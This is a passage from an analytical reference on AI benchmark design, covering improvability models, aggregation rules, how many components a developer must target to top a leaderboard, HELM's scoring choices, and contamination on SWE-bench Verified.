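Haupt and colleagues call *M* the improvability matrix. A diagonal entry is the number of points a component gains when the evaluator adds one unit to its weight. An off-diagonal entry measures spillover, the gain on one task from work done to improve another. If more weight on a coding test also raises math scores, the entry linking coding and math is positive.

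The evaluator's aim is to choose weights that do society the most good. Let *w* list the value to society of a point on each component. After subtracting the lab's costs and the cost of the risk it bears, the best weights are

$$v^* = (M + r\Sigma)^{-1}Mw$$

With a single component of improvability *m* and noise variance *σ²*, this becomes *v\** = *mw*/(*m* + *rσ²*). If *m* is 4, the component should count for 80% of its value to society when *rσ²* is 1, and for half when *rσ²* is 4. Components that are hard to improve get less weight, and so do noisy ones, because labs will not work as hard for a reward that depends on luck.

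When components spill over into each other, the best weights can include one that society does not value. Take two components, each with improvability 2, and suppose that society values only the first. Let *rΣ* be 1 for each component, with no shared luck. Without spillover, the best weights are 0.67 and 0. If the spillover between them is 1, the best weights are 0.63 and 0.13. The second component gets weight because the work that raises it also raises the first, and its luck is independent of the first's. A good battery can therefore include tests that are worthless in themselves, which is one argument for breadth that the model supports directly.

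The model also treats benchmarks too favorably. It defines society's gain as *wᵀy*, so a point on a law exam counts the same whether the lab's AI understands law or was drilled on exam-like questions. To represent gaming, the evaluator has to treat the real task, such as advising a client, as a separate row of *A* with its own value and no weight in the score. The entry of *M* that links the exam to the real task then determines how much good the exam does.

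### An audit of OLMES

Haupt and colleagues tried to measure the value, improvability and noise of each item in OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, MathQA and other benchmarks.

The audit measured value using a survey that asked 1,500 workers which parts of their jobs they would like AI to take over and where they wanted people to stay involved. A language model matched each item to the five work activities it was most relevant to. This measure counts only workers' preferences, not those of consumers, students, scientists or others. OLMES does badly on it. Only 6% of the matches under the automation ranking fall on activities where workers would welcome AI both as a replacement and as an assistant, while 27–29% fall on activities where they want little AI or none. In a sample of 317 items, each of the 52 math items was worse on both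 measures of workers' wishes than at least one general-knowledge item.

To measure improvability, Haupt and colleagues used EvoLM, a family of small models that differ in how much pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning each received. They fitted a straight line for each item to estimate how much each activity raises the chance of a correct answer, then priced each activity. Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve 50.3% of items, reinforcement learning 35.4%, and pretraining 14.3%. Items for which pretraining was cheapest cost a median of 29 times as much to improve as those for which supervised fine-tuning was cheapest. The researchers infer that a plain average encourages labs to work on whatever fine-tuning can fix.

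The estimates for single items are very uncertain. One of the cheapest items to improve is a HellaSwag question about performing tricks with trained dogs, which supposedly takes $385 of supervised fine-tuning to improve by 10%, even though all the fine-tuning data in EvoLM consisted of math problems. When the researchers resampled the data, the item's rank ranged from 194th to 13,373rd out of roughly 14,900. They also dropped items that got worse with more training, which makes the rest look easier to improve than they are.

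To measure noise, they compared copies of one small model that differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Challenge were the noisiest benchmarks. After an adjustment for difficulty, HellaSwag still had about three times the noise of MMLU. The formula would give noisier benchmarks less weight, all else equal.

The audit doesn't estimate the off-diagonal entries of *M*, and Haupt and colleagues leave the calculation of optimal weights to future work. So the audit shows which items are easy to improve, but not whether improving one makes the next easier, which the argument for broad batteries depends on.

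Breadth also has little room to matter in the audit because a lab can only do more or less of three activities: pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The weights affect the lab's choices only through how much each activity raises the overall score. A battery of forty items and one of forty thousand would therefore lead to the same effort if their items respond equally well, on average, to each activity. Breadth changes a lab's behavior only if the lab can aim its work at particular components.

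### Breadth with separate targeting

The example that follows is this reference's own. A battery averages *k* components. The lab can put effort *x* into general improvement, which raises every component by *g·x* and also raises performance on tasks outside the battery. It can also put effort *yᵢ* into targeting component *i*, which raises that component by *s·yᵢ* and does nothing else. Each kind of effort costs half its square. The lab maximizes

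$$g x + \frac{s}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i - \frac{1}{2}x^2 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i^2$$

A unit of general effort adds *g* to the average, so the lab sets *x* = *g* and gains *g²*. A unit of targeted effort adds only *s/k*, because the battery dilutes it, so the lab sets each *yᵢ* to *s/k*. Every component then rises by *s²/k*, and so does the average. The share of the total gain that comes from targeting is

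$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + k g^2}$$

Let *g* be 1 and *s* be 3, so a unit of targeting raises its component three times as much as a unit of general work does.

| Components | Gain from general work | Gain from targeting | Targeting's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 81 | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |

In the strongest version of the argument for breadth, the share of progress that is real rises from one tenth on a single benchmark to nine tenths with 81 components.

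The second column is less encouraging, as the lab does the same amount of general work in every row. Breadth makes targeting not worthwhile, so less of the score comes from it, but the lab then does less work in total and has no reason to put the freed effort into general improvement. Breadth does increase general work if the lab has a fixed amount of computing power and staff and will use all of it. If its squared efforts must add up to 1, general effort rises from 0.32 with one component to 0.71 with nine and 0.95 with 81, while the shares in the table stay the same. Real labs can raise more money but can't always buy more chips at short notice, so they are probably somewhere between the two cases.

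In this example *k* counts separate targeting jobs, which, as the last section noted, can be far fewer than the components on the list.

### Breadth with a shared pipeline

The lab could also build a pipeline, such as software that reads a description of any benchmark and produces thousands of practice problems in the same format. (*Ways to target every component* describes how developers do this.) Effort *z* on the pipeline lifts every listed component by *p·z*, does nothing for any other task, and costs *z²*/2. The lab therefore sets *z* = *p* and raises the average by *p²*, whatever *k* is. The battery no longer dilutes the work, because the lab does it once and applies it to every component.

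With *p* = 2 and 81 components, the lab gains 1 from general work, 0.11 from separate targeting and 4 from the pipeline, so about 80% of the improvement is not general.

| Components | Share not general, no pipeline | Share not general, pipeline with *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 93% |
| 9 | 50% | 83% |
| 81 | 10% | 80% |
| No limit | 0% | 80% |

Adding components cannot bring the share below *p²*/(*p²* + *g²*). With *g* = 1, this floor is 20% when *p* = 0.5 and 50% when *p* = 1, so a weak pipeline does limited harm. Breadth therefore protects a battery only where targeting one component does not make the next one easier to target.

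An evaluator could not tell from the matrix *M* whether spillover came from a good pipeline or from strong general capability. In this example, the entry linking any two listed components is *g²* + *p²*, or 5. A lab with no pipeline and a *g* of about 2.24 would produce the same matrix, although all its spillover would come from real improvement. The labs differ only on a task that the pipeline doesn't cover. More weight on a listed component raises the score on that task by *g²*, which is 1 for the lab with the pipeline and 5 for the lab without it. An evaluator could measure this with a hidden component, meaning one whose items the developer cannot see before the evaluator judges the model, as long as the pipeline doesn't cover that kind of task.

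### Drawing the tasks at random

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyze how hidden tasks change a developer's incentives. They assume that the evaluator and the developer each know about only some of the tasks that matter to society. A fixed, published set of tasks gives the developer no reason to work on anything outside it. They propose that the evaluator draw one task at random from a private collection and score the developer's model on that task alone. The developer's best response is then to maximize its average performance over every task it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

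This can work even for tasks the evaluator has never thought of, because the developer may prepare for them anyway. But it depends on what the developer believes. Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is at most 4*B* times the distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' true importance, where *B* is the largest gap between any two models on any one task. A developer who is sure that evaluators only ever test coding and math will prepare only for those, even if the questions are secret.

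A score based on one task is also far too noisy to rank models. Averaging *k* tasks cuts the variance to roughly 1/*k* of its size, but each round then shows the developer *k* more tasks. In the repeated version of the game, the bound on society's loss after the developer has seen *n* tasks is

$$4B\,\frac{n}{n + F}$$

where *F* is the number of tasks that exist. The loss can't exceed *B* in any case, so the bound stops being informative once *n* reaches a third of *F*. With 1,000 possible tasks, it is informative for 16 rounds of 20 tasks but only three rounds of 100. So a larger test gives more reliable scores and also teaches developers faster what to expect. Fresh questions of the same kinds don't solve this, because the developer learns the distribution they come from. The evaluator has to keep adding kinds of tasks that were missing before.

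### Competition for rank

So far the lab has been alone, but labs often want to beat one another. Haupt and colleagues extend their model to two equal labs competing for a prize that goes to the higher score. Each lab divides its effort in the same proportions as before, so the shares in the tables above would not change. The amount of effort does change, because contestants work harder when luck has less effect on who wins. Averaging more components with independent noise reduces luck, so here a broader battery does lead to more general work. In the example, general effort grows with the square root of *k*. That growth can't continue indefinitely, because the model has a stable outcome only if there is enough luck relative to the size of the prize.

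*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) analyzes a game in which luck plays no part. Each developer has a model whose true quality the evaluator can't see, and can spend money on training that raises the model's benchmark score without improving that quality. Rewards depend only on rank. The paper examines whether this game has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own.

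Suppose lab A's model is slightly better than lab B's, first place is worth $6 million more than second, and B can pass A with $1 million of benchmark-specific training. If neither lab does this training, B profits by starting. Once B is ahead, A should spend enough to retake the lead. If A leads by so much that B can't profitably catch up, B should stop spending. A would then lead without its extra training, so it should stop too, which returns both labs to where they started.

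Chen and colleagues prove three results about such games. They assume that better models score higher after equal training, that training has diminishing returns, and that it is no easier for a weaker model to close the gap at higher scores.

- In any equilibrium, the leaderboard orders models by true quality, except for possible ties.
- If evaluators don't break ties in favor of the weaker model, every developer in an equilibrium spends nothing on targeting. The last-placed lab gets the lowest reward whatever it does, so it stops spending. The lab above it then has nothing to defend against and stops too, and so on up the table.
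- If some lab can pass the one directly above it for less than the extra reward is worth, no equilibrium exists.

So if the competition settles, the models end up in the right order. According to the paper, the usual problem is that the competition never settles, especially when models are so close that a small gain changes the ranking. The ordering result also depends heavily on the assumption about weaker models, which may not hold for the developers evaluators worry about most, those with a mediocre model and an excellent pipeline.

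Chen and colleagues recommend "tune-before-test," in which the evaluator trains every submitted model on the same small amount of data for the benchmark before scoring it. This uses up the easy gains, so passing a rival takes much more training. They tested five sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5 on a pronoun benchmark. Without shared tuning, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of shared tuning, the estimated number of extra steps needed was 384,668. This estimate extends fitted curves more than a hundred times beyond the 3,000 steps observed, so only the direction of the change is reliable. An earlier study of the method, which they cite, found that rankings agreed better across benchmarks after shared tuning and that one capability factor dominated the scores. This suggests that unequal preparation accounts for some of the disagreement between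 benchmarks.

This model has no variable for the number of benchmarks. Each developer has one quality, one score and one amount of benchmark-specific effort. Quality can be a weighted sum of several abilities, but it is still a single number. The theorems therefore neither support nor undermine the claim that breadth discourages gaming.

Breadth could still matter by increasing the cost of passing a rival, which determines whether an equilibrium exists. In the worked example, raising the average by one point through separate targeting costs at least *k*/18, which is 0.06 for one component and 4.5 for 81. This 81-fold increase could in principle stop the race in the same way as tune-before-test. If developers can also use the pipeline, the cost rises only about threefold, from 0.04 to 0.12, which wouldn't stop them from competing for most worthwhile rewards.

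### Competition across several abilities

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which developers divide their investment among several abilities, each with its own weight in the evaluation. Work on one ability can raise others, and developers differ in what they are good at. The paper shows that shared weights can pull very different developers toward the same product. In one example, two developers get quite different results from the same investments, and the evaluation puts 65% of the weight on the second of two abilities. Each developer raises the second ability in its own way and neglects the first, so one ends up with abilities of 0.022 and 0.326 and the other with 0.021 and 0.292.

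They also looked at real competition on LM Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. From March 2024 to September 2026, developers improved more in the categories where they were further behind. A gap that was 10 points larger was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement at the next release, and the relation was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study. One would expect this if developers spend money where a point costs least, which in a broad evaluation is often where they are weakest.

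The data don't show that the evaluation caused this. Customer complaints about a model's weak spots and the spread of techniques between companies could also explain it. Raman and colleagues also treat a higher rating as a real gain in ability, so their results are consistent with developers either fixing weaknesses or learning what voters like in each category.

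## How many components must be targeted to top a ranking

A developer who mainly wants first place may be able to target only part of a battery. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculate how large that part has to be.

A battery can be treated as an election in which the components are the voters and the models are the candidates. Each component ranks the models by score, and the aggregation rule combines these ballots into a leaderboard. A developer who trains a model on a component's test data moves the model up that component's ballot. Voting theorists call the equivalent problem "shift bribery", in which a campaigner pays chosen voters to move one candidate up their lists and tries to win at the lowest total price. In the version that fits benchmarks, each voter charges a fixed price, however far the candidate moves.

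The same calculation can measure how close a contest was. In *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery*, Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat (2019) give the example of a Formula 1 season, with its roughly 20 races as the voters. The smallest total speed-up that would have made a driver champion measures how close that driver came to winning.

### Four ways to combine the ballots

The number of components a developer must target to top a ranking depends on the aggregation rule. In the hypothetical battery below, five models are each scored from 0 to 1 on five components. "Target" is the model whose developer wants it to rank first.

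| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Median | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Target | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Model C | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

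- The mean is the plain average of a model's scores.
- The median is the middle score when a model's scores are in order.
- The mean win rate is the share of rival models that a model beats on a component, averaged over the components. Leader beats three of its four rivals on component 1 and all four on the others, so it wins 19 of 20 comparisons, or 0.95.
- Pairwise majority compares two models at a time. One model beats another if it scores higher on more than half of the components, and the winner is the model that no other model beats.

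The mean and the median use the scores themselves, while pairwise majority and mean win rate use only the order of the models on each component. When no scores tie, mean win rate produces the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter places below it.

### The smallest number of components

Gordienko and colleagues define instance-level robustness as the smallest number of components a developer must train a model on for it to rank first or tie for first, given every model's current scores. In their calculations, they assume that training on a component gives the model a perfect score there and leaves its other scores unchanged.

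Under the mean, the developer should start with the components on which the model has most to gain. Let *m* be the number of components, Δ the gap between the leader's mean and the target model's mean, and *G*₍₁₎, *G*₍₂₎ and so on the possible gains, from largest to smallest. The answer is the smallest *k* for which

$$G_{(1)} + G_{(2)} + \dots + G_{(k)} \ge m\Delta$$

Target trails by 0.10 on average over five components, so it needs 0.5 more points in total to catch up. Raising only component 5, from 0.3 to a perfect 1.0, adds 0.7 points, and Target wins with a mean of 0.74.

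If the battery has 50 components and the same pattern of scores repeats ten times, Target needs 5.0 more points. Gaining 0.7 points on each of seven components yields only 4.9, so it needs eight. With 500 components it needs 72. The count grows with breadth, as the argument for batteries requires, but the share falls from 20% with 5 components to 16% with 50 and about 14% with 500. In a very large battery, this developer could ignore about six of every seven components.

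Target also needs to raise only one component to top the median ranking, since a perfect score on component 5 lifts its median to 0.70, above Leader's 0.65. Under pairwise majority it needs to raise two, because it already beats Leader and Model A on component 1, and two more wins give it three out of five against each.

Under mean win rate, Target must take first place on three components to pass Leader. Initially, Target wins 10 comparisons and Leader wins 19. Taking first place on component 5 adds four wins for Target and removes one from Leader, making the score 14 to 18. First place on component 4 makes it 16 to 17, and first place on a third component makes it 18 to 16.

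The mean is easier to beat because a perfect score brings a surplus. On component 5, Target's 1.0 is 0.4 above Leader's score, and that margin makes up for losses elsewhere. Under mean win rate, coming first on a component is worth only one win more than coming second, however large the margin. In a large field, the share of components a developer needs is roughly

$$\frac{w_L - w_T}{1 - w_T}$$

where *w* is the current win rate of the leader (*L*) or the target model (*T*). A model with a win rate of 0.5 that chases a leader at 0.95 needs about 90% of the components, or somewhat fewer if it picks its worst ones.

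Topping a ranking based on the median or pairwise majority never requires targeting more than about half of the battery's components. A model with perfect scores on half of the components has a median at least as high as any other model's, and no rival can beat it on a majority of components.

### Results on two batteries

Gordienko and colleagues calculated these numbers for every model in two existing sets of results. One was HELM's run of MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects. The other was the Open LLM Leaderboard's run of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-bench, with 4,507 models and 24 tasks. The table gives the median number of components a model needs to come first, for all models and for the quarter of models with the highest mean scores.

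| Rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 6.5 (11%) | 13 (54%) | 9 (38%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 9.5 (17%) | 12 (50%) | 10 (42%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 18 (32%) | 12 (50%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 21 (37%) | 22 (92%) | 18 (75%) |

Mean win rate is the hardest rule to game in every column. The mean is the easiest to game on MMLU, but on BIG-Bench Hard it is about level with the median and pairwise majority when all models count. Several figures for the median and pairwise majority are the upper limits for those rules, which are 29 of MMLU's 57 subjects and 12 of BIG-Bench Hard's 24 tasks.

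The figures for all models are less relevant because the typical model is far from first place, and few developers would try to top the ranking from there. Models in the top quarter are more realistic contenders, and their developers need to target far fewer tasks. Among the 718 models left on BIG-Bench Hard after keeping only each uploader's best, the top quarter needed a median of 7 tasks to rank first under the mean and 13 under mean win rate.

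Few models can reach first place by training on only a handful of components. On MMLU, training on five or fewer subjects is enough for 14% of the 22 models (three) under the mean, 9% (two) under the median, and 5% (one) under both pairwise majority and mean win rate. These counts always include the current leader, which needs no training. Five subjects would therefore have lifted two other models to first place under the mean, one under the median, and none under pairwise majority or mean win rate. The sample is very small, and the 95% uncertainty range for the 14% runs from 0 to 32%.

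On BIG-Bench Hard, targeting five tasks is enough for 0.98% of models to top the ranking under the mean, 1.04% under the median, 0.33% under pairwise majority and 0.49% under mean win rate. The highest figure is about 47 of 4,507 models, but their developers have the most reason to try, so the small percentage is less reassuring than it looks.

### What NP-hardness protects against

Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the set of components that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard. No known method always finds the exact answer quickly as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This difficulty might protect a battery if it kept developers from working out how to rig it.

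NP-hardness is a weak defense because it concerns only the worst cases. Walsh (2010), in *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?*, cites theoretical results suggesting that elections may often be easy to manipulate in practice. Batteries are also small computational problems. Gordienko and colleagues found the exact answers for all 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard and all 22 on MMLU, under all four rules, and the whole analysis, including the statistical tests, took about two hours on a laptop.

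A developer doesn't need the exact minimum. For Borda and similar rules, Faliszewski and colleagues give a method that runs in reasonable time and finds a plan as close to the least total effort as the user likes. If every component takes equal effort to target, a simpler method of theirs targets at most one and a half times the minimum number of components, plus one. If the minimum is 18, the developer trains on at most 28. If the ranking uses the mean and efforts are equal, the developer can find the exact minimum just by sorting the possible gains.

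The theorem would hinder only a developer who insisted on the exact optimum for a very large battery. Any protection from breadth must come from the cost of training on many components and the risk of getting caught.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Gordienko and colleagues deliberately favor the developer by assuming perfect scores after training, but leaked test data may raise a score only partway. If training can add at most 0.2 to any component in the five-model example, Target needs three components under the mean instead of one. It still needs three under mean win rate, because small gains on components 2, 3 and 4 are enough to pass Leader on each, so mean win rate loses its advantage. If training can add at most 0.1, Target needs all five components under the mean and can't come first under mean win rate.

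So the ranking of the rules depends partly on how large the gains are. Perfect scores make the mean look especially fragile, because the mean rewards the size of a gain and the other rules mostly don't. Gordienko and colleagues leave limiting the size of gains to future work. A limit would probably raise the figures for the mean most, but the size of that increase on the real batteries is unknown.

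Gordienko and colleagues reasonably argue that targeting more components makes detection more likely, but the size of the gains also matters. Under the mean, the easiest components to target are those on which the model is worst, and a jump from 0.3 to 1.0 on its weakest subject would look suspicious. Under mean win rate, the developer has to target more components but can stop just above the best rival on each.

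Training on one component's data may affect scores on others, contrary to the assumption of no spillover. If it lowers them, a developer would need to target more components. It may also raise scores on similar components, which would reduce the number needed. The 50-component example has ten components of each of five kinds. If training on one component lifted all ten of its kind to a perfect score, Target would need one training job instead of eight under the mean, and three instead of 24 under mean win rate. MMLU's 57 subjects all use the same multiple-choice format, and some overlap in content, such as high-school and college biology, so the figures for MMLU may overstate the number of separate training jobs needed.

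Some components can also take more effort to target than others. When Gordienko and colleagues measured effort by a component's number of test questions, the median effort needed to win on MMLU was 16% of the total under the mean and 60% under mean win rate. When every subject counted equally, the figures were 28% and 78% of the subjects. The shares are lower with question counts because a developer who can choose will target subjects with few questions. Gordienko and colleagues note that question counts don't measure the true effort of training. If one pipeline serves every component, as in the last section, adding a fortieth may take almost no extra work.

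The calculation also treats rivals' scores as fixed. Competitors release new models during the months a developer spends training, so the developer has to aim to beat a future leader whose scores it doesn't yet know. A cautious developer would therefore target more components. Instance-level robustness is also easier for an evaluator to calculate from existing results than for a developer to calculate in advance.

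### Diverse batteries and unstable rankings

If mean win rate is the hardest rule to game by training, an evaluator might simply adopt it. The main objection comes from Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*. They start from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Adapted to batteries, it concerns rules that use only the order of models on each component, in batteries with at least three components and three models. No such rule can always produce a ranking and also meet these conditions:

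- No single component decides the ranking by itself.
- A model that beats another on every component ranks above it.
- The order of two models depends only on how the components rank those two, and not on which other models are in the comparison.

Mean win rate violates the last condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine components and three models. On four components the order is 1, 2, 3. On three it is 2, 3, 1, and on the remaining two it is 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie with 10 pairwise wins each. Suppose a fourth model is added that ranks immediately behind model 2 on every component. Model 2 gains nine wins and model 1 gains only six, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16, even though the relative order of models 1 and 2 is unchanged on every component. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for model 1, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

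In this example, the newcomer behaves like a slightly weaker copy of model 2. A company could therefore break a tie in its favor by releasing a worse version of its own model, without training on any component. Companies that release a large model and a smaller version of it may do this unintentionally. Gordienko and colleagues hold the set of models fixed, so their count for mean win rate doesn't account for this kind of manipulation.

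Zhang and Hardt tested how much adding weaker models can change 11 existing rankings based on win rates, three of them from HELM. For each ranking, they kept the top fifth of the models and searched for the set of weaker models whose addition would most change the order of those top models. In more than half of the rankings, some model near the top moved by at least half of the possible distance. Ordinary releases would usually have a smaller effect, because the search looked for the most disruptive additions.

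Pairwise majority doesn't have this weakness, but it can fail to produce a ranking. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats accuracy, speed and output length as three voters on MMLU's formal logic questions. A majority prefers GPT-4 to Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 to GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The paper reports such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects. The voters there were metrics, which often conflict. When components were the voters in the rigging study, one model beat every other on both batteries, so there was no cycle at the top.

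Rankings by average score are also unstable. Zhang and Hardt measured this by replacing some of a component's correct answers with random ones. This doesn't change which model is better on that component, but it shrinks the differences between models, which in effect lowers the component's weight in the average. They searched for the mix of noise that reordered the ranking most, and compared the result with the battery's diversity, which is how much the order of the models differs between components. Diversity is 0 when every component gives the same order and 1 when the orders are unrelated.

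SuperGLUE has a diversity of 0.13, and the worst mix of noise reversed 12% of all pairs of models. The Open LLM Leaderboard's six components have a diversity of 0.82, and the worst mix reversed 54% of pairs. Across the batteries that average scores, diversity and the share of reversed pairs correlate at 0.96, but these include artificial batteries at the two extremes, which probably make the correlation look stronger than it would be among real ones. The noise was sometimes severe and could leave as little as 1% of a component's answers intact. But even with at least half of the answers intact on every component, the worst mix moved one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard by 45% of the possible distance.

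This trade-off complicates the argument for breadth, which depends on components that test different abilities. The more differently the components rank models, the more the overall ranking depends on the weights, and the less any one model dominates. To match a leader with a win rate of 0.95, a rival at 0.5 must target about 90% of the components. If the components differ so much that the best model's win rate is only 0.7, the same formula gives 40%. Diverse components should be harder to target with a single technique, but a developer may need to target fewer of them. Neither study measures which effect is larger.

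### Why HELM switched to the mean

The original HELM and its 2023 successor, *HELM Lite*, ranked models by mean win rate. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) explain that the scenarios in *HELM Lite* use different metrics, such as exact matches on exam questions and a word-overlap score for translations, so an average of the scores would be hard to interpret. A win rate means the same thing whatever the metric. Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that a win rate is meaningless without the full list of models compared.

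*HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, March 2025) switched from mean win rate to mean score because a model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison, as in Zhang and Hardt's example, and because small differences in scores can reverse ranks. Win rates can therefore give developers a large reward for a small improvement on a scenario where many models have similar scores. Suppose ten of the 22 models score between 0.700 and 0.709 on one scenario. A gain of 0.01 could move the lowest of them past the other nine, which would raise its win rate on that scenario by 0.43 but its mean score over five scenarios by only 0.002.

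Resistance to gaming was not among the reasons, but Gordienko and colleagues present it as a further criterion that favors mean win rate. HELM's maintainers may not revisit the question soon, since the project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's documentation, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

The new version is also much narrower than the original, with five scenarios covering general knowledge, graduate-level science, following instructions, dialogue and olympiad mathematics. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with a mean of 0.679, mainly because of its high score in mathematics. Other models had the best scores on the remaining four scenarios. Nothing suggests that Google targeted the mathematics scenario, but the result shows that a high score on one component can be enough to put a model first when the ranking uses the mean.

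The tenth-placed model had a mean of 0.609, so it needed 0.35 more points on a single scenario to match the leader. Its average scenario was 0.391 short of a perfect score, so a perfect score on its weakest would have added at least that much. Under the assumptions of Gordienko and colleagues, targeting one scenario would therefore have been enough to put any of the top ten models in first place. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in second place with a mean of 0.674, could have made up the difference with about a dozen more correct answers on the 448 graduate-level science questions.

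## Ways to target every component

Even when an aggregation rule forces a developer to do well on every component, a developer with enough money can target the components of a published battery one by one. The pipeline example showed that breadth protects the battery only when each extra component costs about as much to target as the first, which depends on the developer's method.

### Contamination

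Test questions can leak into training data without any effort by the developer, however many components the battery has. Developers train models on text from the open web, where most public benchmarks are posted, often with their answers. Heiner (2026), in *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*, a talk on behalf of the data company Surge, points out that this can happen without any decision to cheat, because so much data flows into training that keeping test questions out takes active effort. A developer who wants a clean model has to filter for every component, so adding components makes more work for careful developers but not for careless ones.

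Deliberate contamination also takes little extra compute, because all of MMLU's questions would be a small addition to the several hundred thousand examples on which developers routinely fine-tune models. The main obstacles are the risk of getting caught and the secrecy of the test items.

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows how far contamination can spread. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. Each problem comes from a real bug report or feature request in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report or request and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see.

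In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the problem description never gives, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

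That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%, roughly three points above the best score at the time. Inside knowledge is one of the few ways to score higher than that.

OpenAI found signs of such knowledge. Its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter that the task description doesn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from later versions of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. This shows that all three had been trained on some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points that added to any score.

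A compromised component affects every battery that includes it. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) ranks SWE-bench Verified seventh among the benchmarks that developers highlighted in their 2025 release announcements, and fourth among those for closed models. The benchmark is also part of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Breadth limits the damage, though. Contamination that adds ten points to one component raises the plain average of a ten-component battery by one point, and that of a 41-component battery by about a quarter of a point.

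The dilution works only if the other components are uncontaminated, and many benchmarks draw on the same kinds of public code, exams and competitions. Replacing a bad component doesn't always help. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

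### Training on the test task

A developer can also raise a score without using the test items, by training on data that resembles the benchmark's task, such as thousands of multiple-choice questions from other sources. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term "training on the test task" for this practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it cheating, and compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage and the organizers responded by letting everyone train that way.

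They studied 56 base models, which are models that developers have trained on large amounts of text but not yet turned into chat assistants. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers split them at November 2023, because around then developers' technical reports began to describe practices such as mixing question-and-answer examples into the main training text, or choosing that text by its effect on benchmark scores. For each benchmark, they fitted

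$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where *A* is accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c_e* is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. It came to more than 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

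Then they fine-tuned every model on the same practice data before testing it. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 math problems. The newer models' advantage became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks. Older models gained the most, and some rose from chance level to respectable scores. The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice data and comparing them with the originals. The resulting gap resembled the one between newer and older models.

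Another of their experiments is more relevant to batteries. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag are usually scored by which answer text the model assigns the highest probability after the question. Newer models had no advantage over older ones under this scoring. When the researchers rewrote both benchmarks in MMLU's format, with all the options listed, newer models outperformed older ones by about as much as they did on MMLU. When they scored MMLU by the probability of each answer's text, without listing the options, that advantage disappeared. The newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice tests and knew little more than the older ones.

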